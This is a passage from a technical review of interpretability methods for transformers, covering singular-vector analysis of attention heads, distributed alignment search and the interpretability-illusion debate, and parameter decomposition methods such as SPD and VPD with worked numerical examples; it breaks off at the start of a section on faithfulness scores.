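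In the toy model, every token is a sum of concept directions with random strengths. There are 20 concepts but only 10 dimensions. Training rewards the model for recovering the strengths from the sum, which discourages overlap between concepts. It also rewards an attention head for attending when the query token contains one chosen concept and the key token contains another.

Without the head, the 20 directions formed ten opposite pairs, but with it, the two chosen directions became orthogonal to all the others. The QK matrix then had a single large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors matched the two chosen directions. In a larger run with 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the head had to learn 20 pairs, and all 40 directions matched singular vectors.

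The main theorem covers one pair of concepts, $x_1$ in the query and $y_1$ in the key. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be all the concept directions that can occur in each. With unlimited data, training gives

$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,\big[(XX^\top)^{-1}x_1\big]\big[(YY^\top)^{-1}y_1\big]^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This matrix is rank-1, and its singular vectors point along the two brackets. If the concepts are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors match $x_1$ and $y_1$ exactly.

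Otherwise, a singular vector can differ from the direction that represents a concept. Suppose the query has only two possible concepts, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, which are 60 degrees apart. The first bracket is then (1, −0.58), which is 30 degrees away from $x_1$ and at right angles to $x_2$. So the singular vector is the direction that detects $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$.

The theorem assumes much of its conclusion, because the attention pattern that the head has to imitate comes from a matrix of exactly this form. The proof shows that training recovers it. The theorem also covers only one job, so SVD has no other jobs to mix with it. For several jobs, Franco and colleagues argue that the most important pair aligns first and the penalty on overlap then pushes the next pair to right angles with it. They prove a version of the second step for two pairs, and their simulations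 follow this order. A language model's training has no explicit penalty on overlap, but the need to keep concepts readable may have a similar effect.

Concepts in GPT-2 small also seem to be spread very unevenly. Using autoencoder features as a stand-in for concepts, Franco and colleagues measured an unevenness between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Their theorem on approximate alignment requires a value below 0.5. When they made the toy model's concepts about as uneven as GPT-2's, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. But even a random direction would average about 0.61 by this measure, which uses each concept's best match among ten perpendicular singular vectors in ten dimensions.

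### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows a language model's concept directions in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether an attention head's singular vectors align with them. If they do, and only a few concepts matter for a given pair of tokens, then a few singular directions should supply most of the head's relative attention.

One study tracked 12 heads from the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M through training, using a single prompt. The contributions became concentrated in fewer singular directions as training went on, and by the end one to four were typically enough to reach the total. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values. Most heads in GPT-2 also needed only a few directions, as in Franco and Crovella's earlier work.

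Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the concentration of contributions in a few singular directions. This shows that the concentration doesn't come from a few large singular values. But the rotation produces a different QK matrix that the model never learned to use. A stricter control would split the original matrix into rank-1 pieces differently and check whether their contributions are less concentrated. Concentration also can't rule out mixing, since a concept split between two singular directions would still involve only two of the 64.

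### Two jobs that SVD mixes

Suppose an OV matrix has two jobs. When it reads a person's name, along $r_1$, it writes along $w_1$. When it reads a place name, along $r_2$, it writes along $w_2$. The writing directions are at right angles, but the reading directions are only 60 degrees apart because both represent names:

$$r_1 = (0.87,\ 0.5),\quad r_2 = (0.87,\ -0.5),\quad w_1 = (1,\ 0),\quad w_2 = (0,\ 1)$$

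The matrix is the sum of the two jobs, and SVD splits it differently:

$$w_1 r_1^\top + w_2 r_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & 0.5 \\ 0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & 0 \\ 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece on the right reads along $r_1 + r_2$ and writes along $w_1 + w_2$, with singular value $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. The second reads along $r_1 - r_2$ and writes along $w_1 - w_2$, with singular value $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Neither piece matches a single job, because each combines the directions of both.

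| Input | Full output | Sum piece | Difference piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| person's name | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| place name | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | (−0.25, 0.25) |

A researcher might label the pieces "any name" and "person rather than place". Both labels fit the data, but ablating the first piece would damage both jobs equally. A mask over singular directions can't keep one job and drop the other, because it can only scale those directions, not rotate them. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

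The mixing is less severe if one job is much stronger. If the person job is three times as strong, the first singular vector is within 3 degrees of $r_1$, but the second is still 33 degrees from $r_2$. So SVD may find a head's main job fairly accurately but its minor ones poorly.

Both splits add up to the same matrix, so evidence for one over the other has to come from outside the matrix, such as a later component that reads only $w_1$.

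### Nearly equal singular values

These two matrices differ by 0.01 in each entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values of 1.01 and 0.99, and for any input of length 1 their outputs differ by at most 0.014. But the singular vectors of the left-hand matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while those of the right-hand matrix point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), 45 degrees away. A few more training steps could change the weights by this much without noticeably affecting what the head does.

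If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors are equally valid. Only the plane is well defined, so it is safer to treat nearly tied directions as a group. Near ties may be common in attention heads. If a head's 64 singular values fell by a constant ratio and the first was ten times the last, neighbouring values would differ by less than 4%.

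In all the toy runs with several pairs of concepts, Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different strength, so they didn't test pairs of equal strength. Singular vectors can also be the wrong directions even when the singular values are far apart. In the person-and-place example, the values are 1.22 and 0.71, so the singular vectors are stable, but they still mix the two jobs.

### Rank, data and nonlinear functions

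A matrix has no more singular directions than its rank, so the 64 directions of a QK matrix can't give each of 100 jobs its own. Even three jobs in two dimensions can be impossible to recover from their combined matrix. If each job reads a different one of three unit vectors 120 degrees apart and writes it back, the three rank-1 matrices add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, from which neither the directions nor their number can be recovered.

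Franco and colleagues gave their toy head more pairs than it had dimensions. The strongest pairs still got their own singular directions, and the weakest shared the last one. This is encouraging for a head's main functions, but the pairs that shared a direction became impossible to tell apart, and the head could respond to a query concept from one of them together with a key concept from another.

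SVD also does not take the data into account, so it ranks directions by how much the matrix would amplify them, whether or not real text ever varies along them. In the theorem above, recovering $x_1$ from the singular vector requires multiplying by $XX^\top$, which depends on the concepts that occur in the input. This correction considerably improved the match in the toy model with uneven concepts, but for a real model researchers would first have to estimate $XX^\top$.

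Finally, SVD ignores the nonlinear function in an MLP block. For example, suppose two neurons read (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output zero for negative inputs. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes them read along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both input matrices have the same singular values and the same set of possible singular vectors, but the neurons compute different things. For the input (0, −1), both original neurons are off, while one of the rotated neurons is on.

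### Finding directions by their effect

A researcher can instead search for directions that change the output in an expected way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a guess about the network's algorithm, such as that it stores its first and second inputs separately.

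Their example is a small network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. To test whether $h_1$ stores the first input, we can run the network on (0, 1) and insert the value of $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1). If it does, the network should now give the same output as on (1, 1). But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

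The network keeps the two inputs in separate directions rather than separate units, because its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden layer back gives two directions that hold $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and swapping the value along the first direction produces "true". DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, so that swaps produce the outputs that the guessed algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

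DAS uses both the data and the rest of the network to find directions, which need not match neurons or singular vectors. However, it selects directions by how swapping activations along them affects the output, and a swap can have an effect even along a direction the network doesn't normally use.

### A swap through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

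$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the number from the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5, along different directions.

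| Direction swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ works perfectly, although the network never uses that mix to carry the number. The difference between the two runs comes from $h_1$, but the swap spreads it over both units and so turns on $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

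They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the S-inhibition heads' position signal at the last token in two places: the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the IOI circuit, and the residual stream after that layer. They then swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

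| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| the direction that DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, a direction's disconnected part is the part that the block's output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that the name-movers' queries don't read. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation didn't help at all. DAS could find an even more effective direction when the block had random weights, so the effect can't be evidence of something the block has learned.

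The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. The S-inhibition heads write along it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-mover heads' attention between the names.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions facts about how the network represents information, and argue that the test can also reject good directions. In the copying network, $h_3$ itself has a disconnected part. When they removed that part, a swap along $h_3$ kept only 20% of its effect, giving 1.8 instead of 5.

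They got that figure by not rescaling the remaining vector to length 1, although a swap along a direction requires a unit vector. They write in a footnote that rescaling would make $h_3$ look even worse, but it restores the full effect. It also restores the full effect for the misleading mix, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer and both remaining vectors lie along it. Without rescaling, the mix keeps 40% of the effect, more than $h_3$ does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this network. The test can reveal more in GPT-2's MLP block, whose output depends on 768 directions of the hidden layer.

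They also point out that the MLP direction switched the model's answer on only about 4% of prompts, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. For a typical prompt, this would lower the odds for the right name from about 35:1 to about 7:1, a large effect for a block that normally contributes so little.

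The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, DAS could find a direction that just inserts the other answer. The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness, because they tested its direction on new names and sentence templates.

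Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on the attention heads of layer 8. No single head gave an interchange accuracy above zero, and S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%. The layer's whole attention output reached about 48%, so the position signal seems to be spread over several heads. A head with zero accuracy may still carry some of the signal, because the measure counts only swaps that change the answer.

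### What this means for singular directions

The copying network's output weights, (0, 2, 1), form a rank-1 matrix with a single singular direction. Swapping along that direction changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives the intended output of 5. But 80% of the change in output comes through $h_2$, which is 0 on every real input. The swap gives the rank-1 piece the output it would have on the other input, so it shows that this output matters, but not that the network stores the number along the piece's reading direction.

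Most swaps create combinations of activations that the model wouldn't produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common methods, including DAS, produce such combinations. They distinguish harmless departures from the model's natural activations, which don't affect later computation, from harmful ones, which activate hidden pathways. In the copying network, the swap along $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but it differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the unused unit $h_1$. The misleading mix activates $h_2$, which affects the output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support.

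SVD avoids one source of error because it doesn't select directions by how much they change the output. The unamplified pronoun swap in *Beyond Components* also kept the heads' outputs close to their normal range, so it tests whether those outputs can change the pronoun. But a direction that mixes two jobs could pass the same test if the mixture varies with gender and affects the logits. Showing that singular directions are the right units would require comparing them with other rank-1 splits of the same matrices, including learned splits whose directions need not be orthogonal.

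## Can learned weight components cross the boundaries between heads?

SVD mixed the two jobs in the person-and-place example because it uses nothing but the matrix itself. Parameter decomposition also uses the data and the rest of the network. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, or parameter subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Researchers train both vectors so that the model needs only a few subcomponents on any one input and ablating any combination of the others leaves the model's output unchanged. The directions don't have to be at right angles, and the number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix.

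### How ablation can separate two jobs

Suppose a later component discards any value below 0.6 in the output of the person-and-place matrix and passes the rest on unchanged. The table shows what happens when the input is a person's name.

| Pieces kept | Output of the matrix | Values passed on |
|---|---|---|
| all | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| person job only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| SVD's sum piece only | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
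| SVD's difference piece only | (0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) |

We can ablate the place job wholly or partly without changing the later component's output, but ablating either SVD piece changes it. For a place name, we can ablate the other job without changing the output, but ablating either SVD piece still changes it. The split into jobs needs one piece per input and the SVD split needs two, so a method that penalises the number of pieces needed will select the split into jobs.

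A test of the unneeded pieces has to remove them in different combinations, not just all at once. Two pieces might cancel each other, so that removing both does no harm but removing one does. One could even construct a separate piece for each prompt that reproduces the model's output on that prompt when all the others are off. Each prompt would then need only one piece, but the pieces would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Removing only some of the unneeded pieces rules this out, because the pieces left on for other prompts would spoil the output.

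### From attributions to random ablations

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach in January 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Their pieces were not yet rank-1. Each was a full set of weights for the whole network, so one piece could span several layers. Training had three aims:

- The pieces should add up to the original weights.
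- On each input, the few pieces with the highest gradient attributions should reproduce the output by themselves.
- Each piece should have a low rank in as few layers as possible.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but it was hard to use on larger models. Each piece took as much memory as the whole model. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many pieces an average input needs, which nobody knows for a real model. APD also used gradients to estimate each piece's importance, and gradients can misjudge importance, as they do in edge attribution patching.

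In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with all three problems. Their method, SPD, saves memory by using rank-1 subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. Instead of computing attributions, it trains a small network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, a number $g_c$ from 0 (safe to ablate) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

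$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. Training penalises any change in the model's output, and also penalises high importance values. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only where ablating it would do damage, and the number of needed subcomponents can vary from one input to the next.

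The masks in Edge Pruning and *Beyond Components*, by contrast, are fixed for a whole task and directly set how much of each unit to keep.

One of the toy models compresses five input features into two dimensions. Its matrix has rank 2, so SVD can give at most two directions. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed SPD 20 subcomponents, and it used five, one per feature, each with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true direction. APD had found the same directions but made them about 10% too short.

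They then inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input, in the middle of this model. A transcoder trained on such a step could keep dividing it into more and more specialised features. SPD again had 20 subcomponents available but used two, the fewest needed to sum to a rank-2 matrix. APD failed on this model.

A third toy model computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each connected to several neurons. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents, nearly all of which were needed on every input, so they form a single component of rank 50. When a component has a rank above 1, its individual subcomponents have no meaning, because any set with the same sum would work equally well, so researchers have to group them afterwards.

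Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers. A token's importance depends on the tokens around it, so they let the network that predicts importance attend to other tokens. They tested the method on a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP blocks. In the model's task, a special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. This takes a previous-token head followed by an induction head.

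SPD recovered both steps. It needed only one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first head's value matrix. The second head's value matrix had 11, with about five active at a time, which Christensen and Smith believe is because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens to predict. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed (a KL divergence of 0.385, against 0.002 in the second layer), perhaps because attention from most positions in that layer has no effect on the answer.

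### Adversarial ablation

Random masks seldom produce the worst combination. If thousands of unneeded subcomponents each have a small effect, the effects mostly cancel under random masks, and training never includes the combinations in which they add up. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in spring 2026 by a team mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that deliberately chosen masks could make decompositions trained only on random masks perform worse than chance. The team's own method, VPD (for "adversarial parameter decomposition"), therefore trains against a second optimiser, which adjusts the numbers $r_c$ to do as much damage as possible within the limits set by the importance values.

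VPD has four requirements. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights. Each input should need as few of them as possible. Any set that includes the needed ones should reproduce the model's output. And each subcomponent should be as simple as possible. The training loss has five terms:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rand}} + 0.0002\,L_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,L_{\text{sum}}$$

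$L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{rand}}$ are the KL divergences between the original model's output and the masked model's output, under adversarial and random masks respectively. $L_{\text{sum}}$ is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. A remainder matrix holds whatever the subcomponents miss. Its importance is fixed at 0, so the opponent can ablate it too.

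The other two terms depend on how often the model needs each subcomponent. Let $s_c$ be the number of token positions at which subcomponent $c$ is needed, treating importance as either 0 or 1. Then, apart from a division by the total number of positions,

$$L_{\text{imp}} = \sum_c s_c, \qquad L_{\text{freq}} = \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

The VPD team added $L_{\text{freq}}$ because a rank-1 matrix can still do two jobs. In some decompositions, a subcomponent did one thing when its input pointed along its reading direction and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each at four positions. $L_{\text{imp}}$ is 8 whether or not training splits it in two. $L_{\text{freq}}$ favours the split because it is $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the single subcomponent and $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for the two separate ones. If the weight on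 $L_{\text{freq}}$ is too low, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs.

### Decomposing a small language model

The VPD team trained a transformer with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token position.

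The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The loss is the average of $-\log P$ for the correct next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
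| all | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together are nearly equivalent to the original weights. Keeping only the needed ones switches off 98% of the live subcomponents and raises the model's perplexity from about 15 to 19. That increase is modest for so large a cut, but it undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training.

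#### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders for the same model and replaced all four MLP blocks at once. VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active units, whether they counted active units per matrix, per MLP block or by total parameters.

Part of this advantage came from the training objective. VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to imitate the output of each MLP block. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. But those transcoders did well mainly under the conditions they were trained for, such as receiving clean inputs from earlier layers rather than inputs that already contained errors. VPD's results varied less across conditions.

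To compare how easy the units are to interpret, the team gave a language model several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's units scored about as well as those of ordinary transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output, as long as the team ignored importance values below 0.1. This cutoff seems fair because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

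The clearest difference was in feature splitting. The team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, so the limit ranged from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, from about 4,000 to 32,000.

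(This count includes subcomponents that are active at least once per million tokens. Taken literally, that rule should include all 9,972 subcomponents from the earlier count, so it probably ignores small importance values.)

Different runs can find different subcomponents even when the number is stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, cite a comparison of full decompositions of this model from different random starting points. Matching each subcomponent with its closest counterpart gave average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.51 for the reading directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because a higher-rank computation can be divided into subcomponents in many equivalent ways. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the variation is harmless, so a label given to a single subcomponent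 may not apply in a second run.

### One query-key pair in several heads

A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads. A subcomponent of the whole matrix has one reading direction, but its writing vector consists of six slices, one for each head. It can therefore change the queries of every head at once. The same goes for keys. Multiplying the two sums gives the QK matrix of head $h$:

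$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} \big(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h\big)\, v_c\, v_{c'}^\top$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ index the query and key subcomponents, respectively, and $u_c^h$ is the slice of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$. Each pair responds to one direction at the destination and one at the source. These directions are the same in every head, and only the strength of the pair, the number in brackets, differs between heads.

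For example, suppose a layer has two heads and each slice is a single number. A query subcomponent writes 2 in the first head and 1 in the second, and a key subcomponent writes 3 and 2. The pair then has a strength of 6 in the first head and 2 in the second. Ablating either subcomponent reduces both strengths to 0. Applying SVD to each head separately would give two entries, with nothing to show that they belong together.

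Like Pythia and Gemma, this model rotates queries and keys, so the strength of a pair also depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

$$(u_c^h)^\top R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for a distance of $\tau$ tokens. A pair can favour the previous token in this way even if neither reading direction carries any information about position.

#### Previous-token attention

In the model's second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are alive, which gives 720 query-key pairs. Most researchers would label head 1.1 the layer's previous-token head because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several other heads also give that token a good deal of attention.

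One pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, seems to be responsible in all of them. These subcomponents have the largest weights of any in their matrices, and the model needs them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, the pair's strength is highest at short distances and low or negative at longer ones.

The team tested this by ablating query subcomponent 316, which sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends there. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average. They also subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads.

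The second test is more specific, because query subcomponent 316 also works with other keys. The comparison in the first test is somewhat uneven, because most other query subcomponents matter on only a fraction of tokens, and ablating them could hardly change an average over all tokens by much. Still, the two results together are good evidence that a single pair produces previous-token attention in several heads.

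So the label "previous-token head" is misleading here, because it attributes to one head a function that several share and leaves out the other 40% of that head's attention. Some of that attention goes to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries, through the same query subcomponent, 316, and a different key subcomponent, 119, which is needed on 16% of tokens. This second pair also acts in most of the layer's heads, but at different ranges. Head 1.2 attends only to very recent boundaries, while head 1.4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back. The IOI circuit's previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, were labeled in a study of whole heads, which could not have revealed a shared pair of this kind.

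The heads seem to attend to the same place but copy different information from it. If so, the boundary between heads matters little for where the layer attends and more for what it copies. The team compared the directions that each head's OV matrix reads, weighted by how much real activations vary along them, and found that the overlap between heads was about what they would expect by chance, or slightly lower. The differences from chance were small, and the team considers this evidence weak.

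#### A pair that mostly stays in one head

Other subcomponents are less spread out across heads. Query subcomponent 308 responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems" and "remains". Nearly all its weight is in head 1.3, with a smaller amount in head 1.5. It works with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together, the three detect phrases like "it is" and "there are".

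Subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most verbs of this kind, but its importance is usually high only after words such as "it" or "there", not after "she" or "they". Even a large query has no effect on attention without a matching key. The detector is rather crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These examples show that learned subcomponents can cross the boundaries between heads, but not that the heads implement more functions than there are heads, as they do in Anthropic's toy models of attention head superposition.

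### Decomposing only what a task uses

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation. The network that predicts importance for the four-layer model is an eight-layer transformer. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as in the matrices being decomposed. Training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens.

Researchers who care about one behaviour could decompose the model on a few prompts instead. Christensen and Smith did this with GPT-2 small and two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Three in the first MLP block stood out, two for parts of Bryant's name and one for "Woods". Suppressing an athlete's directions in the original model made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other athlete. The model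 could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

The activations from so few prompts cover only a small part of the space. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that training leaves a subcomponent's weights arbitrary in all other directions, so ablating it can have unpredictable effects on other text. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, adds a second stream of ordinary text.

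1. On the target prompts, a sparse set of subcomponents must reproduce the output. An opponent can ablate the remainder matrix and any subcomponent that isn't needed.
2. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on, so the subcomponents don't have to explain that text. Training still penalises them for being needed there.

Anything the target prompts don't use therefore moves into the remainder, and training makes the subcomponents interfere with other text as little as possible.

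Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, using two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some needed for only one of the two lines. Ablating those specific to "np" removed that completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. When they left out the stream of ordinary text, every subcomponent they ablated had serious side effects.

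They also tried a harder test that the subcomponents weren't directly trained to pass. They swapped the writing directions within one pair of subcomponents from an attention value matrix and within another pair from an MLP output matrix. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other tokens hardly changed. This is strong evidence that these subcomponents read and write what their labels suggest. However, "np" and "pd" are short, memorised completions, and broader knowledge is probably harder to isolate.

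A larger target was CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. In the four-layer model, the method took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. With only these switched on, the model still predicted CSS fairly well (KL divergence of about 0.6) but did badly on every other language tested (KL divergence of at least 2).

Targeted decomposition can't recover distinctions that the target data doesn't contain. In the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents for the two import lines, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same text. One reason for the smaller number is that subcomponents in the same matrix can merge if they always act together on the target prompts. The choice of prompts therefore partly determines how fine the units are.

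Redundancy is a problem for both kinds of decomposition. If two mechanisms can each supply an answer, the penalty on importance tends to make training keep one and treat the other as unneeded, much as ACDC drops one of two interchangeable heads. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model with two attention layers that could each do the whole task. Many of the redundant subcomponents ended up in the remainder. They also found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, though not for the import lines. Someone trying to erase a fact from a model could therefore miss a second copy of it.

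### How far the ablations hold

The VPD team tested the finished decomposition by running a longer adversarial search for harmful masks. The search could still ablate only what the importance values allowed, and it had to use the same choices for all 128 passages in a batch.

| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
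| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability can't produce a KL divergence above 10.8. After 160 steps, the opponent has made the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing by ablating only subcomponents that are supposed to be at least partly unneeded. The requirement that any combination be safe to ablate therefore holds only against a fairly weak opponent.

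But complete robustness may be unrealistic. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each add a little noise, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise adds up to zero when all of them are on or all are off, but an adversary who keeps only the positive ones gets a total of 5. Nobody would choose that combination by accident, and the subcomponents are still unneeded in the ordinary sense. The team suggests that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to make when they study or edit a model, but they haven't worked out how much robustness that takes. They think a better decomposition could be considerably more robust than this one. They also doubt that circuits from ordinary learned masks would pass such a test, since training never exposes those circuits to partial or adversarial ablations.

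It is also unclear how well the approach will work in larger models. The largest language model fully decomposed in these studies has 28 million parameters without its embeddings, and the largest used for targeted decomposition has 85 million. In response to the VPD team's announcement on the Alignment Forum, a reader objected that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* relies on each subcomponent mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important circuits, such as one for sustained deception, might be active on many.

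A member of the team replied to this objection that the method found the previous-token pair even though the model needs it on nearly every token. The team member conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were always active. Query subcomponent 316 could be such a case. It takes part in attention both to the previous token and to punctuation, and because the model needs it almost everywhere, the penalties create little pressure to divide it further.

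## How can circuits found at different levels be tested and compared?

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues' masks keep about 9% of the singular directions, while an Edge Pruning circuit keeps about 1% of the edges. Because directions and edges are different units, these percentages don't show that the edge circuit is nine times smaller.

An edge carries a component's whole output to one later component, while a singular direction of an OV matrix carries one part of a head's output to every later component. If a head writes along 64 directions and 20 later components read its output, there are 1,280 combinations of a direction and a reader. Keeping one edge keeps 64 of these, and keeping one direction keeps 20. They share only one combination, so neither selection contains the other. A circuit with 1% of the edges can also use most of the model's weights, because a single edge brings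 in a whole head or MLP block.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

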